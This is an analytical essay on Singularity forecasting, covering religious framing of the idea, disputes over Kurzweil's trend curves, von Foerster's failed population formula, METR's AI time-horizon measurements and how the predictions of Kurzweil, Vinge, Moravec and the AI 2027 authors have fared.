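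In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Lincoln Cannon (2011), then the Mormon group's president, replies to a magazine article that warned against describing the Singularity in religious terms. He agrees that the Singularity isn't a religion in itself but sees no harm in such terms, because he doesn't regard religion as a weakness. He rejects blind faith. The faith he recommends is trust that takes account of how little people know and how far they can shape the future. He also expects the religious view to prevail because it motivates people more.

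Cannon (2008), in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism*, had already translated the four biases into Mormon terms. He answers optimism with the scriptural warning that the Millennium won't end evil, and pessimism with the teaching that the earth is supposed to become heaven. He argues against fatalism that some prophecies of disaster are warnings meant to make people act. (In the Book of Jonah, for example, God spares Nineveh after its people repent.) He answers messianism by saying that everyone is called to be a savior.

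Cannon therefore accepts the whole resemblance but denies that it counts against the forecast. His position also shows that taw's argument works only for someone who thinks all such prophecies are false. Someone who believes that some are true, and that the rest of what they foretell is still to come, can count the resemblance in the Singularity's favor. But Cannon's claim that religion motivates people concerns the belief's usefulness, and gives an outsider no reason to think the forecast more likely.

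Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned against framing AI in religious terms. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he objected to AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets with a mission to save everyone, and he thought it dangerous to treat practical goals as religious ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, he similarly criticized people who think about AI's dangers in a quasi-religious way.

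Amodei concedes in both essays that people in his field think and talk in religious terms. But his advice against this concerns how to discuss the future, and his own predictions are still enormous. In the 2024 essay, he suggested that powerful AI could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. Leaving out the religious tone makes such a forecast easier to examine but no more probable. Amodei also heads a company that raises money on its forecasts, which gives him reasons to want them to sound sober.

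## Whether the trends hold and what they can support

Kurzweil says he is extrapolating from measured trends, so his critics can check how well such trends have predicted the future. The record is good for technology prices over a decade or two, but there is much less evidence for the larger claims people base on those prices.

### The milestone plot

Kurzweil's countdown chart of great events shows his broadest trend. He treats the chart as evidence that change has accelerated for billions of years, though he doesn't use it to set dates. To avoid the charge that he had picked the events himself, he combined fifteen lists of milestones from articles by his opponent Theodore Modis.

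In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained how weak the fourteen lists he had gathered were. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer gave him one without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and the other twelve lists had heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole span from the Big Bang to the internet with dates. Kurzweil added a fifteenth list, which was an average of thirteen of the others, and counted it as another independent source.

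The chart plots the gap between each milestone and the next, so its shape depends on how people group events. Most of the dates on the standard list Modis made from his sources are averages of several events close together. Someone who treats the computer and the internet as one milestone gets a longer gap than someone who separates them.

A more serious problem is that people remember recent events in finer detail. Suppose a historian lists one great event from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 years ago, one from ten years ago and one from last year. The gaps are 900, 90 and 9 years. Each gap is nine tenths of the age of the earlier event, so the points fall on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The line on the chart could therefore come from accelerating change or from fading memory. Other evidence, such as the growth of population and output, does show that change sped up after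 1800.

Kurzweil answers that lists of great events by experts in many fields produce much the same line, so it can't come from one person's taste. That would be a good answer if the lists were independent. Even then, averaging them wouldn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, such as favoring recent events because they are closer to their own time.

### Modis's S-curves

Modis also thinks Kurzweil has the wrong curve. In his view, all growth in nature is logistic, like that of rabbits in a fenced field.

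In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) complains that Kurzweil relies on R², a measure of correlation, to show that exponential curves fit. A steep straight line and a nearly flat one correlate perfectly with each other, so a high R² doesn't show that a curve has the right shape. Modis instead used chi-square, which adds up the squared distances between the data and the curve, so a lower figure means a better fit. For the output of the American economy, he got 3,250 with an exponential and 1,112 with a logistic. Part of the logistic's advantage is automatic, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling, and letting the ceiling vary can only improve the fit.

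In 2006 Modis estimated how much growth a trend has left after what Kurzweil calls its "knee". He used three cases whose ceilings he thought he knew (world population, American oil and Moore's law) and put the knee at between 3 and 28 percent of the ceiling. He concluded that a trend has less than a hundredfold growth left after its knee. Kurzweil's graph has supercomputers reaching 6 × 10^23 operations per second in 2045, so by this rule they could never pass 6 × 10^25, but Kurzweil forecasts 10^50 and beyond.

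According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that his exponentials will eventually turn into S-curves, but so long after the Singularity that it makes no difference. Kurzweil relies on a chain of small S-curves to keep growth going until then, but Modis answers that such a chain follows a large S-curve, which also flattens. In Modis's model, each small curve lasts longest around the middle of the large one, so shrinking product lifetimes are a sign that a technology is nearly exhausted.

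Modis is right that growth has limits, but his method of locating them has a poor record. If total American oil production followed a logistic curve, annual output would never recover after its peak. Output fell for decades after 1970, but shale drilling brought it back, and it passed the 1970 record in 2018. Modis also placed the midpoint of Microsoft Windows' lifespan at Windows XP, the version that had gone longest before being replaced, and expected the line to end by the late 2020s. Windows 10 later went longer than XP had before its successor appeared.

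The two men's curves also gave different dates for the next major milestones. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis says the exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. His logistic curve put the next one around 2033, and he suggests it may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics and other fields. But Modis decides what counts as a milestone. Someone else could count the smartphone and the advances in neural networks of the 2010s, and conclude that the exponential predicted well.

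### How far ahead people can predict prices

In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues tested technological trends more carefully by using the earlier part of each data series to predict the later part. They used cost and production data for 62 technologies to compare six proposed laws, including a general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, in which costs fall by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their main result that Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was not far behind.

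Moore's law and Wright's law predict almost the same costs when production grows exponentially. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years, then costs fall 20 percent every two years, and nobody can tell from the prices alone whether time or production is responsible. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law overpredicts, the other usually does too, by a similar amount. Their predictions differ when the growth rate of production changes. If production starts to grow more slowly, Moore's law predicts that costs will keep falling at the same rate, while Wright's law predicts that they will fall more slowly. The sociologists would expect such a slowdown in a trend that depends on customers and investors.

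Nagy and colleagues also found that the square root of the logarithmic error grows linearly with the length of the forecast, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the logarithmic error. A forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years would be wrong by a factor of about 5 (1.5^4) after twenty.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explained such errors with a simple model and tested it on 53 technologies. Each year, the logarithm of the cost moves by a constant amount plus a random shock. A forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive or because the forecaster misjudged the constant from limited data. If the shocks are independent, the size of the typical error is proportional to

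√(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from misjudging the constant. With ten years of data and shocks of about 10 percent a year, the typical error is a factor of 1.6 after ten years, 2.2 after twenty and 4.1 after forty. Farmer and Lafond also allow for shocks that tend to persist from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger.

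These results support Kurzweil's method. If computing per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a factor of 4.1 is only about three years' growth, so a forecast made forty years ahead could still be useful. But the formula assumes that the same process continues, so it doesn't cover a change such as the failure of Dennard scaling. Farmer and Lafond also give a range of likely costs for each year, while Kurzweil gives a single year. Both tests concern the cost of technology, so they don't show what people will be able to do with it.

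### Nordhaus looks for acceleration in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate at Yale, asked whether economic data show signs of an approaching singularity. He defines this as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth rise sharply.

According to Nordhaus, the main question is how easily information technology can substitute for other inputs, such as human work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Above 1, firms can keep replacing workers with cheaper machines. Below 1, the work that only people can do becomes a bottleneck. An example with invented weights shows how much this matters. Let output be

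Y = (0.3K^ρ + 0.7L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where K is information capital, L is labor and σ is the elasticity. Start with one unit of each, then make K a million times larger and leave L alone. If σ is 1.25, output rises about 4,800 times. If σ is 0.8, it rises only about 3.9 times, and no amount of extra computing can raise it above 4.2 times.

Nordhaus used an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 in a typical simulation, with technology improving by 10 percent a year. Growth accelerates in that model even though the pace of innovation never changes. So an economic singularity requires only that machines keep getting cheaper and can do most jobs, not that they improve themselves.

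Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with the data. Productivity growth should have been accelerating, but it was slowing. Capital's share of income should have been heading toward 100 percent. According to *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of the six predictions. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the paper, says that Nordhaus takes the tests to mean there will be no singularity before 2100.

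The tests are evidence against the view that the transformation was already visible in the economy. They are weaker evidence against a sudden break, because the economy could look normal in the years before one. His date is also an extrapolation from slow trends, and the data predate the language models of the 2020s. Repeating the tests every few years would be more useful than relying on the date.

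### Infinite population on November 13, 2026

An extrapolation can fit the past very well, pass its first tests and still fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. This is hyperbolic growth, which also appears in some models of the Singularity. Von Foerster thought this happened because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population produces better technology, which supports still more people. The curve typically missed the data by only about 7 percent.

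At t = 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the predicted population is infinite. That date is Friday, November 13, 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. The fit was uncertain by five and a half years either way, so the exact day was partly a joke. He and his colleagues used the result to argue for controlling population growth.

To check the formula for 1960, subtract 1960 from 2026.87 to get 66.87. Raising that to the power of 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion. The same calculation for later years gives these results:

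| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Annual growth the formula requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14.4% |

The day before the deadline, the formula gives about 62 trillion people. There were a little over 8 billion.

For three decades the forecast looked too cautious. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the deadline. But the percentage growth rate had started to fall around 1970. The total stayed above the formula's prediction for more than twenty years afterward because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required.

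The cause was mainly a fall in birth rates, as Faktoje (2024) explains. Von Foerster's equation related growth only to the number of people, so it couldn't allow for parents who wanted smaller families. It also ignored the biological limit on births. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so growth of 14 percent a year would require more than half of them to give birth every year, even if nobody died.

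The good fit didn't even establish the date. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with a different exponent that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. Choosing an S-curve doesn't solve the problem either. Modis got a ceiling of roughly 9 billion when he fitted one to population since 1900, but a ceiling of 1.75 trillion in the year 2700 when he used data since the time of Christ.

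### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend in AI today concerns the length of the tasks that machines can complete. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, calls this the time horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI systems. A system's horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long they take skilled people. A system with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish such a task.

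METR later enlarged the set to 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how it works. People typically attempt each task about four times, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 percent of the tasks, where it couldn't get valid timings, it uses an expert's figure instead. A computer program marks the AI's attempts. METR then fits a curve for each system, in which p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes:

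log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α measures the system's ability, and β measures how quickly tasks get harder as they get longer. At a 50 percent success rate the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if this continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI could do many month-long tasks within five years. But the doubling time depends on where the fitted line starts. METR's data have given about 207 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes in February 2025, and extending each trend from that point gives very different dates:

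| Horizon | 89 days | 131 days | 207 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work week (40 hours) | June 2026 | January 2027 | March 2028 |
| Work month (167 hours) | December 2026 | October 2027 | May 2029 |
| Work year (2,000 hours) | October 2027 | January 2029 | May 2031 |

Measurement errors matter much less than the choice of trend. In March 2026, a correction to METR's calculations lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent reduction is about a third of a doubling, so it delays a projected date by one month on the fastest trend and two months on the slowest.

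Progress has already outpaced the slowest trend, if the latest report is right. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information for the claim that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 40 hours by Astra's release in September 2026 implies a doubling time of about 104 days, which is between the two faster trends. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks during that period.

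### The edge of the task set

METR had to change its tasks because the old set was no longer hard enough. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that estimates above that were unreliable because so few tasks were long enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it would take about eleven months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

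*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on software businesses, deals with the problem by leaving out horizons above 16 hours. It fits trend lines from 2019 and from 2023, and repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different samples of models. It warns that the resulting range still doesn't include uncertainty about the tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings are easier than others. They estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI systems and compared this with how long it took people. Tasks that took people between two and thirty minutes were about equally hard for the machines. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They didn't dispute the exponential growth, but warned that among longer tasks there might be more ranges where difficulty barely rises with length,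 or some where it rises unusually fast, and nobody can tell which from the shorter tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published its expanded task set, which includes longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Progress on some abilities is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

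### Does the horizon measure real work?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar, asks for data at 95 or 99 percent, and points out that the tasks cover only software. He is right that the horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a model in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task. In that model, a system with a 16-hour horizon at 50 percent has a horizon of about five hours at 80 percent and only 14 minutes at 99 percent. But requiring a higher success rate shortens horizons without slowing their growth. If horizons double every few months, the 99 percent horizon grows from 14 minutes to 16 hours in less than two years.

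The complaint that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out, as METR itself acknowledges, that a program has to be able to mark every answer, the AI doesn't deal with other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer, so progress on these tasks may be faster than progress elsewhere. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and chose them from too narrow a group. From the start, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR said that abilities were clearly increasing very fast in some sense, but that the connection to real-world impact was unclear.

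Companies have since published data on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI systems succeed 80 percent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR timed skilled newcomers to the code, and a specialist who knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam also finds that the length of task on which OpenAI's systems succeed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied.

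OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The systems did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March. At a 23 percent success rate, the horizon more than doubled in seven months. The systems seem to be improving quickly on long tasks and only slowly becoming reliable on short ones, though researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave them.

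The Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research institute, is a broader measure that combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Naam reports that about five points have corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At that rate, a rise of 17 points in 13 months implies a doubling every 3.8 months, close to METR's latest figure. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from one odd set of tasks. But the benchmarks mostly consist of questions that a program can mark, so both measures may share a bias. Unlike METR's hours of work, index points also have no meaning outside the index.

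### The ladder of claims

People often move from one of these trends to the whole Singularity as if they were a single claim. There are at least five, and each needs more than the one before:

| Claim | Trend data |
| --- | --- |
| Computing gets cheaper | More than a century of prices |
| Machines become more capable | Several years of scores, mostly on tasks that a program can mark |
| Machines speed up their own improvement | About a year of measurements at a few companies |
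| Society is transformed | Long economic series, without the predicted acceleration when Nordhaus tested them |
| Death ends | Long series on life expectancy, which rises too slowly |

The evidence for self-improvement is new and hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* draws on the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI, a figure it called very uncertain. It also said Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam adds that two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, think higher spending and other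 inputs explain much of the speedup.

Even if METR is right, research that doubles its pace and then holds steady produces faster exponential growth rather than an intelligence explosion. A single year of data can't show whether each gain will lead to another at least as large. Von Foerster had nearly two thousand years of data and a similar mechanism, in which more minds produced more growth, but the feedback still stopped.

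Whether machines transform society depends on things that no benchmark measures, such as whether firms reorganize their work and customers trust machines to do it. In Nordhaus's model, the outcome also depends on the elasticity of substitution. A machine that did nine tenths of every job might still leave the economy short of people to do the remaining tenth.

Kurzweil expects the end of death to follow soon. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, describes his belief that people alive in 2029 will still be alive five hundred years later. For people to stay ahead of aging, their remaining life expectancy would have to increase by at least a year every year. In the longest-lived countries, life expectancy at birth rose by about three months a year from the middle of the nineteenth century to the end of the twentieth, largely because fewer people died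 young. No one is documented to have lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. Researchers may find a treatment that stops aging, perhaps with the help of AI, but no existing trend predicts when.

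## What happens when predicted dates pass

Some of the dates that Singularity writers predicted have passed, and others are close. Critics expect believers to act like followers of a failed prophet and explain how the prediction was true after all, whereas scientists are supposed to admit the error and change whatever produced it. Many people in both groups do neither, so it is safer to define honest revision before examining anyone's record.

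### Tests for an honest revision

1. Was the claim precise enough for people who disagree about the future to agree on whether it came true?
2. Did the forecaster fix a date, or give a probability for each date?
3. When the date passed, did the forecaster admit a miss?
4. Did they change the model behind the date, or only the date?
5. Can the new version fail too?

When Christ did not appear in October 1844, some of William Miller's followers decided that the date was right but that he had entered a new part of a sanctuary in heaven, which nobody on earth could check. Harold Camping likewise said in May 2011 that an invisible judgment had taken place, but he kept October as the date for the physical end of the world, which people could check. In 2012 he admitted his error and gave up setting dates. Preachers can therefore make checkable predictions and admit their errors, and engineers may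 fail to do so.

A forecaster can honestly move a predicted date. Suppose someone gives superhuman AI a 5 percent chance of arriving in each coming year if it hasn't already arrived. They will think it more likely than not to arrive within about 13.5 years. If ten years pass without it and they learn nothing else, their estimate will still be 13.5 years, so the predicted date will have moved back by ten years. This reasoning doesn't excuse Kurzweil and Moravec, because they read particular years off rising curves. If they have to keep postponing the year, the curve or the threshold was wrong.

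### Kurzweil grades himself

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86 percent of the total.

Kurzweil called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. He argued that he had made his forecasts by the decade, and that his critics had accused him of being wrong by decades or centuries, not by a few years. His example was a bet he made in 2002 with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges talk by text with a hidden computer and hidden people and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil wrote that if a computer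 passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil's vision of the future would still be essentially correct.

He has a point against anyone who says "never". But he also says that inventors fail mainly because of bad timing, so it is odd for him to adopt a rule for excusing it. He predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, a respectable forecast that missed its date, since IBM was building one for 2012.

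The predictions Kurzweil marked "correct" are a bigger problem. He had predicted that personal computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry, and as evidence he cited music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. He marked "essentially correct" his claim that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, but he included the printer on the desk and expected the separate cores of a single processor to bring the total to a dozen. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* criticizes such loose interpretations. In 2005 Kurzweil told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010, but he meant that they would be small and inside other objects.

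### What volunteers made of the same predictions

Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports how outsiders rated Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, divided the forecasts into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people rated statements for him, and a second group did so through the volunteering site Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and collected 3,078 ratings from 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages for that round.

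| Year forecast | Who judged | Statements | True or nearly | Undecided or partly true | False or nearly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | Kurzweil | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The last row adds to 101 because of rounding. Within it, 52 percent of the ratings were plain "false".

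The volunteers were probably not hostile, since Armstrong recruited them on LessWrong, where many people take superhuman AI seriously. But the two groups that judged the 2009 forecasts differed by 12 points, so neither figure can be treated as Kurzweil's true score. The score also depends on how an assessor divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list split this into two statements, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true, although the second is hardly a prediction.

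Dan Luu, a software engineer who compared futurists' records in 2022, scored Kurzweil at 7 percent and the economist Bryan Caplan at 100 percent. He attributed Caplan's score mostly to very conservative predictions and to taking the other side of other people's bad bets. Such percentages mean little without a measure of how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's, and he called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

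The 2019 results suggest where his method fails. Five statements were judged false by every volunteer who rated them, and all five described virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images that could fool people about who was in the room. The forecasts about software did better. One reader pointed out that speech recognition and translation on a phone had arrived only in the last few years of the decade, and that few people in 1999 would have expected them.

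Several readers thought Kurzweil's predictions were right but his dates were too early. If he is always ten years early, most of his predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he says, counting from 1999, they should be true in 2039. Both are legitimate revisions because each could turn out to be false. A ten-year delay would move his Singularity from 2045 to 2055, while doubling the wait from 2005 would move it to 2085.

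Kurzweil hasn't adopted either correction. In 2024 he kept his dates, though his account of the software had changed. He has also missed on the measure he trusts most, calculations per dollar. In 2001 he said that in about twenty years, $1,000 would buy 20,000 trillion calculations per second. A graphics card that sold for $1,500 in 2020, about $1,000 in 2001 money, did about 36 trillion in standard arithmetic, which is about 550 times too few, or nine doublings short. Such chips do less precise arithmetic several times faster, but that closes only part of the gap.

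Unlike Kurzweil's review of his own predictions, his bet with Kapor has a fixed date, detailed rules and outside judges. Three judges will each talk with the computer and three human rivals, for two hours each. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations when it had instructions to play a character. Fooling a suspicious judge for two hours is much harder, but Kurzweil's side of the bet looks far more plausible than it did in 2002.

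### Vinge's range and Moravec's machines

Vinge's record is easier to judge because he wrote down so little. In 2008 he repeated that he would be surprised if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2030, and he died in 2024 without changing his range of 2005 to 2030. That prediction has not failed yet, but the range spans 25 years, and he never said how unlikely he thought a date outside it was.

The same 1993 paper makes a narrower claim that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023. Nobody can say whether the claim came true, because the only way to prove that people have the means is to build such an intelligence. Vinge's later minimum, a machine that passes for human in conversation and runs much faster, is easier to test but too weak. Language models arguably met it in short conversations, and people did not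 have to discard their models of the world. The clearest sign he gave that would show he was wrong, hardware leveling off in the early 2000s, appeared only in part. Clock speeds leveled off, but transistor counts kept rising.

Moravec publicly revised the assumptions behind his forecast of when computers would match the brain, and both versions could be proved wrong. In *Mind Children* (1988), he estimated that matching the brain would take 10 trillion operations per second, and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Ten years later, he raised the requirement tenfold but still expected home computers to meet it before 2030, because computers had been improving faster than he had assumed.

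Moravec was about right on hardware. A $2,000 graphics card of 2025, roughly $1,000 in 1998 money, does about 100 trillion operations per second, if arithmetic on a graphics chip counts as the instructions he had in mind. In *Robot* (1999), he expected general-purpose household robots with the mental power of a lizard by about 2010, then mouse, monkey and human levels at ten-year intervals. But the household robots people could buy in 2010 were single-purpose machines, such as robot vacuum cleaners. That robots fell behind schedule while computing power kept to it counts against his view that AI advances at the pace of its hardware. He also expected social interaction to be among the last human abilities machines would match, but language models could do much of it while robots still struggled with laundry.

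### Do forecasters place the event within their own lifetimes?

Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds tended to expect the technology around the time they turned seventy. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and Kevin Kelly gave the name "Maes-Garreau law" to the idea that people predict a technology they long for will arrive just before they die. If the law is true, it is good evidence that people base these dates on hope.

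Kurzweil fits the law fairly well, though one case can't establish it. He was born in 1948 and will be 81 in 2029, by which time he expects medicine to be close to outpacing aging. He would be 97 in 2045, so he needs the first prediction to come true if he is to see the second.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people tend to predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. They set aside conditional claims and plans for building AI, which left 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. Where they could find the predictor's age, they compared the predicted date with the predictor's life expectancy. Only about a fifth of the predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, before or after, so the law failed the test.

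They found instead that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, in old forecasts that had already failed as well as in recent ones. A date that far off is near enough to interest a funder but distant enough that nobody will ask about it soon. Forecasters who predict AI in twenty years may also sincerely believe it.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their exchange is a small example of the error correction the tests require. People still repeat the finding, but that dataset doesn't support it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, from the 1956 Dartmouth conference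 that launched AI research to Kurzweil's book, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident.

Later surveys avoid one weakness of such collections, which is that people who publish a date are unusual. Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people:

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50 percent |
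| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The predicted date stayed put for six years and then moved 13 years closer in one, after the release of ChatGPT, so it didn't recede as the years passed. Seniority made little difference to the dates researchers gave in the 2016 survey. This is some evidence against the Maes-Garreau law, which implies that senior researchers would give earlier dates because they have less time left. But the answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116 instead of 2047. Researchers whose answers to such similar questions are 69 years apart don't have a well-worked-out forecast, so their agreement on any one date is weak support for it.

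### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had earlier been one of the volunteers judging Kurzweil's 2019 predictions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reviews his own 2021 forecast for the years to 2026 and finds most of it right. Some of the mistakes were predicting events too late. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022.

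Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that when the group began writing *AI 2027*, the scenario's timing was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and the group has since said that the scenario ran faster than its members' medians. A reader who saw only the title would reasonably think that the group expected 2027.

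AI Futures Project graded its predictions much more carefully than Kurzweil graded his. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared how fast each quantity had moved with the scenario and put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was predicted to rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The paper also acknowledges an error in a graph published with the scenario. METR's time horizon was growing at 66 percent of the pace on that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace the project's model had actually implied.

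They averaged the predictions by category because seven of the 15 concern computing power. The mean of the individual predictions is higher, at 75 percent. A later, preliminary update independently put the pace at about 75 percent.

In the story, the takeoff starts at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after April 2025. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff starts in December 2027 and the story ends in the middle of 2029. At 75 percent, the takeoff runs from August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors added a further delay because they expected spending on computing to grow more slowly.

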